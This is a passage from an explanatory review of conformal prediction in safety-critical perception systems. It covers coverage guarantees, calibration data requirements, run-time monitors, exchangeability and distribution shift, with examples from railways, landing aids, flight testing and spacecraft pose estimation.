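A detector without conformal calibration would also have to process about 30,000 independent test images without error to support the same claim with 95% confidence. Calibration lets a less accurate detector meet the target by enlarging its answers, but it does not reduce the data required.

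In *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems tested whether conformal prediction could provide the strong guarantees that safety-critical applications would require. They applied it to then state-of-the-art classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 categories in its standard version, and concluded that it "fails to deliver the required guarantees".

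They supported this conclusion by connecting prediction sets to top-k accuracy, which is the share of images whose true label is among the k labels that the network ranks highest. Suppose the true label is among the network's top ten labels for 99% of images. If each prediction set contains at most ten labels, taken from the top of the ranking, coverage cannot exceed 99%. To reach 99.99%, some sets must extend much further down the ranking to include the true labels of the hardest images.

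This negative result does not contradict the theorem, because a set of all 1,000 labels always has full coverage. It is best read as showing that the sets would be uninformative at the required level. The paper is also short and covers networks from 2023. A better network ranks the true label higher on difficult images and would need smaller sets, so the result should not be taken as a judgment on current classifiers. A better network would still need as many calibration examples, because that number depends only on α and the confidence required.

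### Wide sets, second chances and human users

Recht also thinks that researchers care too much about whether they can prove a guarantee and too little about how wide the resulting intervals are. He points out, for example, that two data points are enough to produce sets with 95% coverage. If those are two calibration examples, the threshold is infinite, so the set contains every possible answer. His criticism is fair when the theorem is the only evidence. It applies less to the railway and runway teams, who reported how much their boxes grew as well as how often the boxes contained the object.

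Recht also argues from *recourse*, the chance to correct an action that turns out badly. He argues that if a decision has several stages of recourse, the accuracy of the prediction bands hardly matters. The ability to respond when a prediction is wrong matters more, and single predictions followed by corrections can lead to nearly optimal decisions. For instance, a doctor can change a treatment that does not work, and an aircraft several kilometres from the runway can discard a poor position estimate when the next image arrives.

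Hullman replies that a doctor still has to choose something today. A list of possible diagnoses might remind a hurried doctor of a condition they would have overlooked, or it might distract them with irrelevant ones. In a comment on her post, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees that a long series of low-stakes decisions may need little information about uncertainty, but he disagrees for a single large decision that is hard to adapt. His example is an election forecast that gives a candidate 49% of the vote with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single prediction would be that the candidate loses, but if the forecast's errors are normally distributed, the candidate has more than a one in three chance of winning.

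The strength of the argument from recourse seems to depend on how much time is left to correct an error. The argument is persuasive for a signal that will appear in many more frames before the train reaches it, but much less so for a pedestrian a few metres ahead. An applicant who relies on recourse needs evidence that the system will detect its errors in time, and coverage does not provide that evidence. Recht also points out that acting on predictions can change later data. For example, a train that brakes whenever its detector reports a signal may approach signals more slowly than the trains that recorded the calibration images, and exchangeability may then fail.

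Hullman argues that the value of a prediction set depends on how people use it, and her group tested this experimentally. In *conformal prediction and people*, Hullman (2024) describes a study in which participants labelled images under one of four conditions: no help, the model's top label with its confidence score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a split conformal set with a target coverage of 95%.

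On images like those in the training data, the conformal sets had little advantage over the other displays from the model, and they reduced accuracy for some kinds of image. The sets averaged about 11 labels for easy images and 30 for hard ones. On images that differed from the training data, the averages rose to about 17 and 61, and a few sets had more than 100 labels, but participants were still slightly more accurate with these sets than with the top label or the top ten.

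The conformal sets probably helped on the unfamiliar images because they more often included the right answer. On the unfamiliar images used in the experiment, coverage was 95% for the conformal sets, 83% for the top ten labels and 70% for the top label. The formal guarantee did not apply to those images, so the result supports showing people the sets more than it supports the theorem. Hullman says her findings are most relevant where a developer expects conformal sets to degrade less sharply than the alternatives, and she doubts that a developer would usually know this in advance. She also describes image labelling as a low-stakes and slightly contrived task.

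A separate randomised trial was more favourable. Its researchers reported in a comment under Hullman's earlier post that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. That comparison isolates the benefit of letting set size vary from case to case. The two experiments give some reason to show people prediction sets, but neither establishes that the 95% guarantee itself improves their decisions.

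### A set is not a probability distribution

A prediction set separates the possible answers into those it includes and those it excludes, without giving a probability for each. Bayesian prediction starts from a model of how the data arise and produces a *predictive distribution*, which assigns probabilities to all the possible answers and can be updated with new evidence. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* that a conformal set cannot generally replace such a distribution.

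Combining two sensors is a simple case where the difference matters. Suppose a camera puts an obstacle at 40 m and a radar puts it at 42 m. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 m for the camera and 1 m for the radar. The 90% intervals are then 36.7 to 43.3 m for the camera and 40.4 to 43.6 m for the radar.

With only the intervals, the engineer can keep the distances that both contain, 40.4 to 43.3 m. The true distance is outside this overlap if either interval misses it, so the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 80%. With the full distributions, the engineer can weight each sensor by its precision, which gives an estimate of 41.6 m and a 90% interval from 40.1 to 43.1 m. Both results are 2.9 m wide, but the second has higher coverage. However, the second method requires knowing the shape of the errors and that they are independent, while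 the 80% figure holds without either assumption.

Datta and colleagues also point out that the prediction set for an image, unlike a correct predictive distribution, can depend on which other kinds of image were common in the calibration data, even if they have no bearing on this one. Suppose a distance estimator's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m in dry weather and between 0 and 4 m in rain. If 10% of the calibration images show rain, a 90% target gives a margin of about 0.97 m. If half of them show rain, the margin is 3.2 m. The margin for a dry image more than triples, although nothing about dry images has changed. Dividing each error by its typical size in that weather solves the problem in this example, provided the developer has measured that size correctly.

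Datta and colleagues' most theoretical argument concerns someone who treats conformal outputs as degrees of belief and revises them as each new observation arrives. They prove that this person can face a collection of bets that each look favourable under the revised beliefs but lose money overall. The collection has to be infinite, so the practical danger is small. But the proof means that these outputs can't, in general, be read as consistent beliefs and passed from one stage of a system to the next.

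For an engineer, the main question is where in the system the set will be used. Datta and colleagues recommend conformal methods as a check on the final output, and a probability model for any uncertainty that the system will update, combine with other evidence or use inside a controller. In the sensor example, the engineer could combine the camera and radar first, then calibrate the combined estimate on held-out data. Even if the assumed error curves were wrong, the resulting interval would have 90% coverage under exchangeability, though it might be wider. A Bayesian distribution is not guaranteed that coverage if its model is wrong, and fully trustworthy models are hard to find for neural networks that process images.

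*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) points out that coverage also doesn't determine what the system should do with a set. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues give one answer, for decision makers who want the best result they can count on with a chosen probability. They prove that prediction sets are the right form of uncertainty for this goal, so an engineer with this kind of requirement does not need a full distribution. They also prove that the best policy is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. If the interval is 38 to 42 m, the vehicle should brake hard enough to stop within 38 m. With 80% coverage, it will then stop in time in at least 80% of cases on average.

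A prediction set is less suitable when overlooking an improbable answer would do great harm. A commenter under Hullman's post about the experiment imagines a chatbot that diagnoses users from their symptoms. Heartburn may be more probable than a heart attack, but the best advice may still be to go to hospital. If a model gives heartburn a probability of 97% and a heart attack 2%, the set may contain only heartburn, and a policy that considers the worst outcome within the set will ignore the heart attack. Someone with reliable probabilities could weigh the 2% chance against the harm of missing a heart attack. A developer without them could calibrate separately on confirmed heart attacks, so that the set omits "heart attack" for at most, say, 1% of the patients who are having one. The developer would need at least 99 confirmed heart attacks to do this, and more people with heartburn would go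 to hospital unnecessarily.

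## The case for using conformal sets inside a monitored system

Some engineers accept most of the sceptics' points but still use conformal prediction as part of a larger system, in which another component acts on the prediction set. A planner may avoid every position in the set, or a large set may trigger an alarm or a fallback to a simpler, safer procedure, such as breaking off a landing. Separate safeguards deal with what the coverage guarantee leaves out, such as weather absent from the calibration data.

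Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey the use of conformal prediction in autonomous systems. Traditional verification tools check every possible behaviour of a system, which becomes impractical when the system contains large neural networks. Statistical methods cover only a chosen share of behaviours. Of these methods, Lindemann and colleagues favour conformal prediction because it is simple, general and fast. They recommend combining checks before deployment with monitoring in service. They particularly value the coverage theorem because it leaves the choice of nonconformity score open, so an engineer can pick one that matches the safety question.

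### From perception errors to a guarantee for a whole run

A vehicle or aircraft estimates its position hundreds of times in succession, and one bad estimate may cause a collision. If a margin covers 95% of individual estimates, a run with 251 of them will probably contain several misses. The developer could divide the 5% miss rate among the time steps, as in the Bonferroni correction for the four sides of a box. But that leaves about 0.02% per step, and a finite margin would then require at least 5,019 calibration runs.

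Giving each run a single score, its largest error, is much more efficient. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) uses this score for a system that cannot measure its full state (position and velocity) and must estimate it from noisy measurements. The method has four steps.

1. Carry out M calibration runs with the same controller as in service, and record the true state as well as the estimated one.
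2. For each run, compute the distance between the true and estimated states at every sampling time, and keep the largest as the run's score.
3. Compute the conformal threshold from the M scores in the usual way, and call it q.
4. In service, have the controller treat a state as safe only if every state within q of it is safe. For obstacle avoidance, this amounts to enlarging each obstacle by q.

The guarantee follows in two stages. If the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, the usual rank argument shows that the new run's largest error is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever that happens, the true state is within q of the estimate at every sampling time. The controller has kept every state within that distance safe, so the true state is safe too. Therefore

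P(the system stays safe throughout the run) ≥ 1 − α.

Each data point is a whole run rather than a single frame, so errors within a run may depend on one another in any way. A finite margin at a 5% miss rate requires only 19 calibration runs. The miss rate is still an average over runs, so runs that begin in a difficult state may fail more often.

The second stage depends on several premises unrelated to conformal prediction. The developer must know the equations of motion and the limits on disturbances such as gusts. The system must start in a state from which the controller can keep it safe. Jahanshahi and Chen compute these states in advance, assuming the worst disturbance at every moment. In service, a safety filter changes the controller's intended action only as much as needed to keep the system within these states. If no available action can do this, the guarantee lapses. The software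 can detect when this happens, so that is a natural time to start a fallback.

They tested the method in simulation on an object moving in a plane between circular obstacles of radius 2.0. With 500 calibration runs of five seconds each and α = 0.05, q was the 476th smallest score, 0.0742. They report that the system was safe in more than 95% of runs and attribute the excess over 95% to the worst-case assumptions in the rest of the analysis.

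One of the premises seems to fail in this example. Jahanshahi and Chen sample every 0.02 seconds and cover the gaps by assuming that the error changes by at most 0.0146 per second, but the simulated disturbance alone can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second along each axis. The correction is small. With the limits stated for the simulation, their formula gives a margin of about 0.084 at the end of each gap, instead of 0.0745. The example still shows that an assessor has to check the control assumptions as carefully as the calibration.

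The method also partly addresses Recht's point that acting on predictions changes later data. A larger margin makes the controller behave differently, which may change the errors and therefore the margin. Jahanshahi and Chen generate their calibration runs with the controller and safety filter in place, and repeat the calibration until the margin settles. In their example, the control input cancels out of the error, so the margin does not affect the errors, and the simulation does not test how well repeated calibration works when it does.

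### Margins that depend on the system's state

A single margin for the whole run has to cover the largest errors. Suppose a car's position error is at most 5 cm on a straight road but reaches 40 cm at a corner. A margin based on each run's largest error will be about 40 cm everywhere, and the developer may be unable to show that the car stays in its lane even on the straight road.

The excess grows when the developer uses the margin in *reachability analysis*, which computes every state the system could reach at each time step and checks whether any is unsafe. A larger error bound enlarges the reachable set at the first step, and the analysis carries that extra uncertainty into the next. After dozens of steps, the set may be so large that it touches a wall, even though no real run comes near one.

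*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into regions and gives each its own error bound. A run's score for a region is its largest error while the system is in that region. The developer divides the total miss rate among the regions, for instance 3% for a straight and 2% for a corner. The probability that at least one bound fails during a run is then at most 5%, the sum of these rates, as in the Bonferroni correction. If no bound fails, the system stays within the computed reachable sets.

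A search program chooses the regions by trying many ways of cutting the state space into boxes and dividing the miss rate among them, then keeping and recombining the best ones. It favours small bounds in regions the system visits often, especially early in a run, because early uncertainty has the most time to grow. Geng and colleagues use one group of runs to choose the regions and another to calibrate the bounds, because using the same runs for both would cause the same kind of leak as choosing a model on its calibration set.

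The baseline was an existing method whose bounds vary with time, so the results do not measure the gain over a single bound. The first test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the reachable sets had a total width of 4.36 over 90 steps, about 21% less than the best time-based result of 5.51. Coverage on 2,000 test runs was 95.2% with the seven regions and 94.2% with the time-based method, against a target of 95%.

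With only two regions, the new method's total width was over 9, much worse than the time-based method's, and it needed at least four regions to beat every time-based result. More regions also made verification slower, because the verifier must analyse a reachable set separately on each side of any boundary the set overlaps. The seven-region analysis took 256 hours, compared with about 48 for the time-based method.

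In the second test, a one-tenth-scale racing car used laser range measurements to take a corner, and the regional bounds improved only slightly on the time-based ones. The total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 m², compared with 2.469 m² for the best time-based result, and the analysis could show that the car stayed about 21 cm from the walls instead of 20 cm. But the regional bounds had higher coverage, 97.5% compared with 94.6%, so the two methods were not equally cautious.

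Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images in the Mountain Car test as a distribution shift. The network was trained on sharp images, but the calibration and test runs both used blurred ones. The result therefore shows that calibration can compensate for a network's poor performance in known conditions, but not what happens when conditions change after calibration.

### An alarm with a chosen miss rate

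When a human can intervene in a system, the conformal calculation can determine when to warn them. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, designed an alarm of this kind for test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. In their simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies full rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alarm should sound at least 0.25 seconds before that happens.

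The monitor uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then scores this prediction by comparing it with examples from earlier simulated runs. The score is the squared distance to the nearest example from an unsafe run minus the squared distance to the nearest example from a safe run, so a low score indicates danger.

Feldman and colleagues calibrate the alarm on unsafe runs only. With 50 unsafe runs and an accepted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest score, and the alarm sounds at or below it. A new unsafe run has at most a 5 in 51 chance of scoring above the threshold, so the alarm misses no more than 10% of *the runs that become unsafe*. This miss rate is more useful than overall accuracy, which can be high for an alarm that never sounds if unsafe runs are rare. But the method requires examples of failure. With 50 unsafe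 runs, it cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2%, and even 50 might be hard to collect outside a simulator.

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so an alarm that sounded on every flight would satisfy it. Feldman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 calibration sets and 500 test runs, and the average miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. They also plot the share of safe runs that finish without an alarm, and describe it as good across the range of miss rates. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, did better, but they prefer the general score for cases where nobody can write the safety limit as a simple formula.

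Even a modest false-alarm rate can be harmful when danger is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 manoeuvres would become unsafe, and the alarm catches 18 of them. If it also sounds in 10% of the 980 safe ones, the pilots will abort 98 manoeuvres unnecessarily, more than five for every justified alarm. They might well begin to ignore the alarm.

The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft is a random draw from the simulator's range of aircraft, so the 10% figure no longer applies if that range is wrong. A quarter of a second is very little time for a pilot to react, so a warning that meets the specification might still come too late to help.

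### Three kinds of run-time monitor

A *run-time monitor* is a component that checks inputs or outputs in service and rejects those that seem unsafe to use. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort these monitors by the problem they are meant to catch:

- **Operating conditions.** The monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. It usually applies explicit rules to data such as position and speed, which makes it the easiest kind to verify.
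- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The monitor checks whether an input differs from the training data, for example because an image is unusually dark. It does not look at the network's output.
- **Failures of the model itself.** The monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or its output, since a network can fail on a familiar input in permitted conditions.

Dario and colleagues put conformal prediction in the last of three groups, along with other ways of estimating an output's uncertainty. On this view, a conformal set does only that job and should not be expected to detect snow or a camera fault.

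They tested one monitor of each kind on runway detection, though none of the three was conformal. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. The second measured four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The third compared the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew any box that did not match it closely.

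| Monitors in use | Errors not rejected (% of all images) | Correct outputs rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model failures | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The last column follows from the published figures. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, because together they removed nearly as many errors as the sum of what each removed alone. Undetected errors fell from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images. But the monitors also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the detector had handled them correctly. The error rate among the remaining images was still 17.7%, compared with 20.2% among all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced undetected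 errors to about 12% of all images, so most of the reduction came from using fewer images.

The monitor for unfamiliar inputs was more useful when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Severe random noise raised the detector's error rate to 81.6%. This monitor rejected every noisy image, while the monitor for model failures left errors on 76.9% of them. Neither monitor was reliable against every corruption. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the detector made errors on 38.6% of images, and the monitor for unfamiliar inputs reduced this only to 32.7%.

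The case for a monitored system depends on other safeguards covering what the conformal guarantee leaves out. This experiment supports dividing the work this way but does not yet show adequate performance. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use. The monitors were deliberately simple, so better designs may perform much better.

### A landing system that checks geometry instead

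Methods other than conformal prediction can also give a monitor a statistical basis. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal. A network locates the four corners of a runway and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. The system then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners, and computes where the corners should appear from there.

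Four corners in an image have eight coordinates, while position and orientation have six unknowns, so the system can use the two extra measurements to check consistency. If the network puts one corner in the wrong place, usually no position and orientation will fit all four. The system divides each mismatch by its predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the errors are normally distributed with those standard deviations, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. The engineer can then set a threshold for a given false-alarm rate, and the system rejects any image whose sum exceeds it.

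The test used runway images from the LARD collection, as did both other runway studies. The predicted uncertainties were close to the actual errors but slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. To simulate a fault, they shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m, imitating a mistake the network had made. The faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones.

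This check can reject a particular image because its corners are inconsistent with one another, which a fixed conformal margin cannot do. It uses the known shape of the runway and does not require the true position in service. However, it can miss correlated errors. If all four corners move sideways by the same amount, the result may look like a consistent view from an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect a fault when the errors are perfectly correlated.

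The false-alarm rate also depends on the assumed error curve. The engineer could combine the two approaches by setting the threshold from the ranked mismatch scores of normal calibration images instead of the chi-squared curve. The limit on false alarms would then hold without assuming normally distributed errors, provided the images were exchangeable. Neither threshold would limit how many faults the check misses. For that, the engineer would need a calibration set of real faults, like the unsafe runs in the flight-testing study, rather than a single artificial fault.

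### What filtering does to coverage

Adding a monitor changes which inputs reach the conformal step, and this can invalidate the original calibration. Suppose a developer calibrates on all images with a miss rate of 5%, then adds a filter that accepts half of them. If the rejected half consists of images the detector handled well, all the misses are in the accepted half, where the miss rate is 10%. In general,

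miss rate among accepted inputs ≤ α / (share of inputs accepted).

The three runway monitors accepted 59.2% of images, so a 5% miss rate over all images could be as high as 8.4% over the accepted ones. If the monitors rejected mainly difficult images, the miss rate over accepted images would be below 5%, but the original guarantee does not ensure this.

The developer can fix this by applying the same filter to the calibration set and calibrating only on the examples that pass. This works if the data are independent draws from one distribution, the developer chose the filter without using the calibration data, and its decision on each input depends only on that input. The accepted calibration examples and any new input that passes are then independent draws from the distribution of accepted inputs. If m calibration examples pass, the rank argument applies to their m scores and the new one,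 so coverage among accepted inputs is at least 1 − α.

Calibrating only on images that the filter accepts leaves less calibration data. If the filter accepts 592 of 999 images, the threshold for a 5% miss rate is the 564th smallest of the 592 scores. A finite threshold for a 0.1% miss rate requires at least 999 scores, so the full set was just large enough, but the 592 accepted images are too few.

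The new guarantee can also hold when conditions change after deployment, provided the filter rejects the affected images. Suppose fog becomes twice as common, and the filter rejects every foggy image. If nothing else has changed, the accepted images still come from the same distribution, so coverage among them is unaffected. If the filter lets some foggy images through, their share of the accepted images will rise, and coverage may fall.

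A filter that depends on the calibration data needs more care. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses the size of the prediction set as the filter, for tasks such as recognising traffic signs. The monitor accepts a set with exactly one label and raises an alarm if there are several. It gives a separate warning for an empty set, which may indicate an unfamiliar input.

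Boursinos and Koutsoukos describe the accepted labels as having the chosen error rate, but average coverage does not guarantee this. The error rate among accepted labels can be twice the chosen one, as in the earlier example of 500 single labels. Filtering the calibration set does not directly solve the problem, because the calibration data determine the threshold, which in turn determines which sets have one label. The developer can instead run an ordinary held-out test by freezing the whole monitor and measuring how often its accepted labels are wrong on fresh examples.

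In a control system, a filter also changes the rest of the run, for example when the monitor rejects several images in a row and the aircraft climbs away. Calibration runs therefore need to include the monitor and the fallback, just as Jahanshahi and Chen's included the safety filter. A guarantee for accepted inputs does not cover the climb, so the developer needs separate evidence that the fallback is safe and that the system can tolerate using it as often as the monitor triggers it.

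## What exchangeability means for a deployed perception system

Every guarantee described so far, whether for a single box, a whole run or an alarm, assumes exchangeability. On a benchmark, a developer can make the assumption true by shuffling an archive of images before splitting it into calibration and test sets. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), a paper on detecting when a model needs new training, points out that permuting a dataset ensures exchangeability. Good coverage in such a test confirms that the theorem and the software work, but it is weak evidence about a camera in service, because the images the camera will encounter cannot be shuffled with the calibration images.

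### Exchangeability and independence

Exchangeability requires every example to come from the same distribution and the new example to be related to the calibration examples in the same way as they are related to one another. The examples do not have to be independent.

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with two observations that can each be 0 or 1. Half the time, two fair coin flips determine them. The other half, one is 0 and the other is 1, in random order. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 3/8, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/8. Swapping the two observations changes none of these probabilities, so they are exchangeable. But if one observation is 0, the other is 1 with probability 3/4 rather than 1/2, so they are not independent.

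In perception, this kind of dependence often comes from a hidden factor that all the images share. Suppose the cameras on a fleet of trains differ slightly in focus. A developer picks one train, calibrates on randomly chosen images from its camera, and uses the threshold on the same train. The images share that camera's focus, so across the fleet they are dependent, but they are still exchangeable. If the developer moves the threshold to a second train, the new images differ in focus from the calibration images, and exchangeability fails. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) restates de Finetti's theorem that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of this kind, in which the draws are independent and come from one distribution once the hidden factor is fixed.

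### What an operational design domain leaves open

A declared operational design domain does not ensure that service data match the calibration data, because it does not fix how often each permitted condition occurs. Marginal coverage depends on those frequencies.

A margin might cover 99% of daytime errors and 59% of night-time errors. If 10% of the calibration images show night scenes, coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. An operator who runs half of its services at night would get only 79% coverage, even though every image is inside the declared domain.

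*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this kind of change by mixing the same 26 image domains in different, often very uneven, proportions. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target in some mixtures. Calibrating for the worst domain kept coverage far above the target in every mixture, so the prediction sets were larger than necessary.

The frequencies of the true answers matter too. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that practitioners can easily overlook this, for instance when a disease is more common in one region than another. The same problem could arise on a railway line with many more red signals than the calibration lines if the detector performs worse on red signals.

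A developer could declare the domain and the expected share of each condition within it, then collect calibration data in those proportions. The operator would then have to show that its routes and timetable produce those proportions, which is a much stronger commitment than staying within a list of permitted conditions.

### Successive frames

Successive frames from a moving camera are nearly copies of one another. Boursinos and Koutsoukos studied the consequences in *Selective Classification of Sequential Data Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*. They used a German collection of 43 types of traffic signs, which contains both separate images and sequences of 30 frames filmed as a car approaches. The prediction sets missed the true sign about as often as intended on the separate images, but more often on the sequences. The gap between actual and intended coverage on the sequences averaged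 4.2 percentage points over chosen miss rates from 0.1% to 20%.

Similarity between test frames doesn't by itself change the expected miss rate, so something else probably contributed to the observed rate. Only a tenth of the sequences were in the test set, so a few difficult signs could have shifted the average. The training and calibration frames also came from the same pool of sequences. If frames from one sequence were in both sets, the calibration frames were near-copies of training frames, and the model's errors on them would have been too small to represent its errors on new sequences. An auditor should therefore check that the developer split the data by sequence.

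Treating the frames as independent evidence made the problem worse. When Boursinos and Koutsoukos combined the p-values from successive frames using Fisher's method, which assumes independence, the gap increased to 8.6 points with two frames and 20.8 points with nine. Doubling the average p-value, which is valid under any kind of dependence, reduced the gap to 0.6 points with four or five frames.

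### One hundred landing approaches

Suppose a developer records 100 landing approaches of 500 frames each, pools the 50,000 errors, and sets a threshold for a 5% miss rate. With independent frames, the coverage of that threshold would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. But fog, a low sun or worn runway markings usually last for a whole approach. If the frames of an approach all succeed or fail together, the developer has only 100 separate pieces of evidence, and the standard deviation is

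√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

Most systems would be somewhere in between. The usual formula for clustered samples divides the number of frames by 1 + 499ρ, where ρ is the correlation between misses in two frames of the same approach. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 50,000 frames give as much information as about 980 independent ones, and the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

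The developer can avoid the problem by treating each approach as one data point. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, do this for vehicles steered directly from camera images. They predict whether the vehicle will still be safe some frames later, and they take each calibration example from a separate run so that the examples are independent. They note that their guarantee is relative to the fixed dataset they resample from, so it still depends on how well those runs represent conditions in service.

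Taking one score per approach, such as its largest error, gives 100 calibration scores. A finite threshold then requires a miss rate of at least 1/101, or about 1%. With 50,000 independent frames, that minimum would have been 0.002%. Only recording more approaches can lower it, so filming each one at a higher frame rate would not help.

The choice of unit also affects how well a miss rate measures danger. A detector with a 5% miss rate per frame might have about 25 isolated misses in every approach, or it might be perfect on 19 approaches and leave the runway outside the box in every frame of the twentieth.

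At 30 frames per second, an isolated miss lasts a thirtieth of a second, and a tracker that combines recent frames can usually bridge it. If misses were independent, the probability that the detector misses in ten given successive frames would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The detector that fails for a whole approach gives the aircraft no usable box for about 17 seconds. Averaging over frames would not help, and might make the wrong answer look reliable because it is steady.

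Scoring each approach by its largest error ranks these two detectors in the wrong order, because the one with scattered misses fails at least once in nearly every approach, while the other fails in only 5% of them. A developer could instead score each approach by the largest error that persists for ten frames in a row. The threshold would then limit how often a new approach contains ten frames in a row with errors above the margin. The developer would also need evidence that the rest of the landing system can tolerate nine such frames in a row.

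### Synthetic and selected calibration data

Labelled images from service are often scarce, so developers of spacecraft navigation systems usually calibrate on computer-generated ones. Two studies from 2026 measured the resulting loss of coverage on SPEED+, a public dataset for estimating a satellite's position and orientation. It contains about 60,000 computer-generated images and 9,531 real photographs of a physical mock-up, some in diffuse light and some under a harsh lamp that imitates the sun.

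In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) calibrated a deliberately simple estimator to 90% coverage on 1,000 synthetic images. Coverage stayed at its target on other synthetic images, but on real images the prediction sets contained the true orientation only 21% to 38% of the time in diffuse light and 9% to 15% under a harsh lamp. The synthetic and real images had matching distributions of distance and orientation and differed only in appearance, so an operational design domain that specified only distance and orientation would have admitted all the real images.

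*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) uses a different kind of network, which locates 11 known points on the spacecraft. The conformal step draws a disc around each point, and the prediction set contains every position and orientation that puts all 11 points inside their discs. Sometimes no position and orientation fits, and the empty set serves as a warning. A *silent failure* is a nonempty set that excludes the true position and orientation.

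| Target coverage (%) | Coverage, diffuse light (%) | Silent failures, diffuse light (%) | Coverage, harsh light (%) | Silent failures, harsh light (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80.4 | 8.0 | 66.0 | 18.1 |
| 80 | 31.2 | 41.3 | 10.6 | 40.9 |
| 70 | 10.4 | 43.5 | 1.5 | 26.0 |

At a target of 95%, however, coverage was 96.6% in diffuse light and 96.8% under the harsh lamp. This is probably because the network fails badly on a few synthetic images, which pushes the 95% threshold above the errors on most real images. The theorem does not guarantee this effect, and lowering the target by only 5 points reduced coverage under the harsh lamp by 31 points. A developer who tested only the 95% target might have wrongly concluded that synthetic calibration was adequate.

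Both studies used a mock-up in a laboratory, so they don't measure coverage in orbit. Dolgov's estimator was also weak, with an average orientation error of about 18° on synthetic images and more than 80° under the harsh lamp, even in its best versions. The loss of coverage will differ for other systems, but in both studies the prediction sets failed on real images without a reliable warning. Chenni and colleagues recovered most of the lost coverage by making the calibration images look more like real ones.

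Selecting images for quality can have a similar, usually smaller, effect. If annotators discard the 4% of frames that are too blurred to label, a margin might cover 95% of the remaining frames but only 50% of the blurred ones. The deployed system processes the blurred frames too, so the miss rate would be 6.8% instead of 5%.

### New conditions and the system's own actions

Weather, sensors and sites also change after calibration. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested enlarged boxes on several collections of driving scenes. The researchers counted the boxes that overlapped their object poorly before enlargement but contained all of it afterward. There were noticeably fewer of these on CODA, a collection unlike the detector's training scenes, than on familiar collections. The paper concludes that conformal prediction cannot fully compensate for a detector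 that has become worse.

A comparison from medicine shows how far coverage can fall between sites. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for detecting kidney disease against a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on test data from the original source. On a small demonstration set of patients from elsewhere, all five had coverage below 30%.

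As Recht pointed out, a system's own actions can also change its inputs. An inspection drone that flies closer whenever its prediction set is large will take more close-up images than the drone that recorded the calibration data. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) studied this feedback in systems that choose their next data point, and note that the change can accumulate from step to step. They prove that a weighted form of conformal prediction could in principle keep its coverage for any data distribution. In general, the calculation needs the relative probability of every possible ordering of the data, so it is practical only in special cases, such as when the developer knows how the system's choices alter its inputs.

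### Testing the assumption in service

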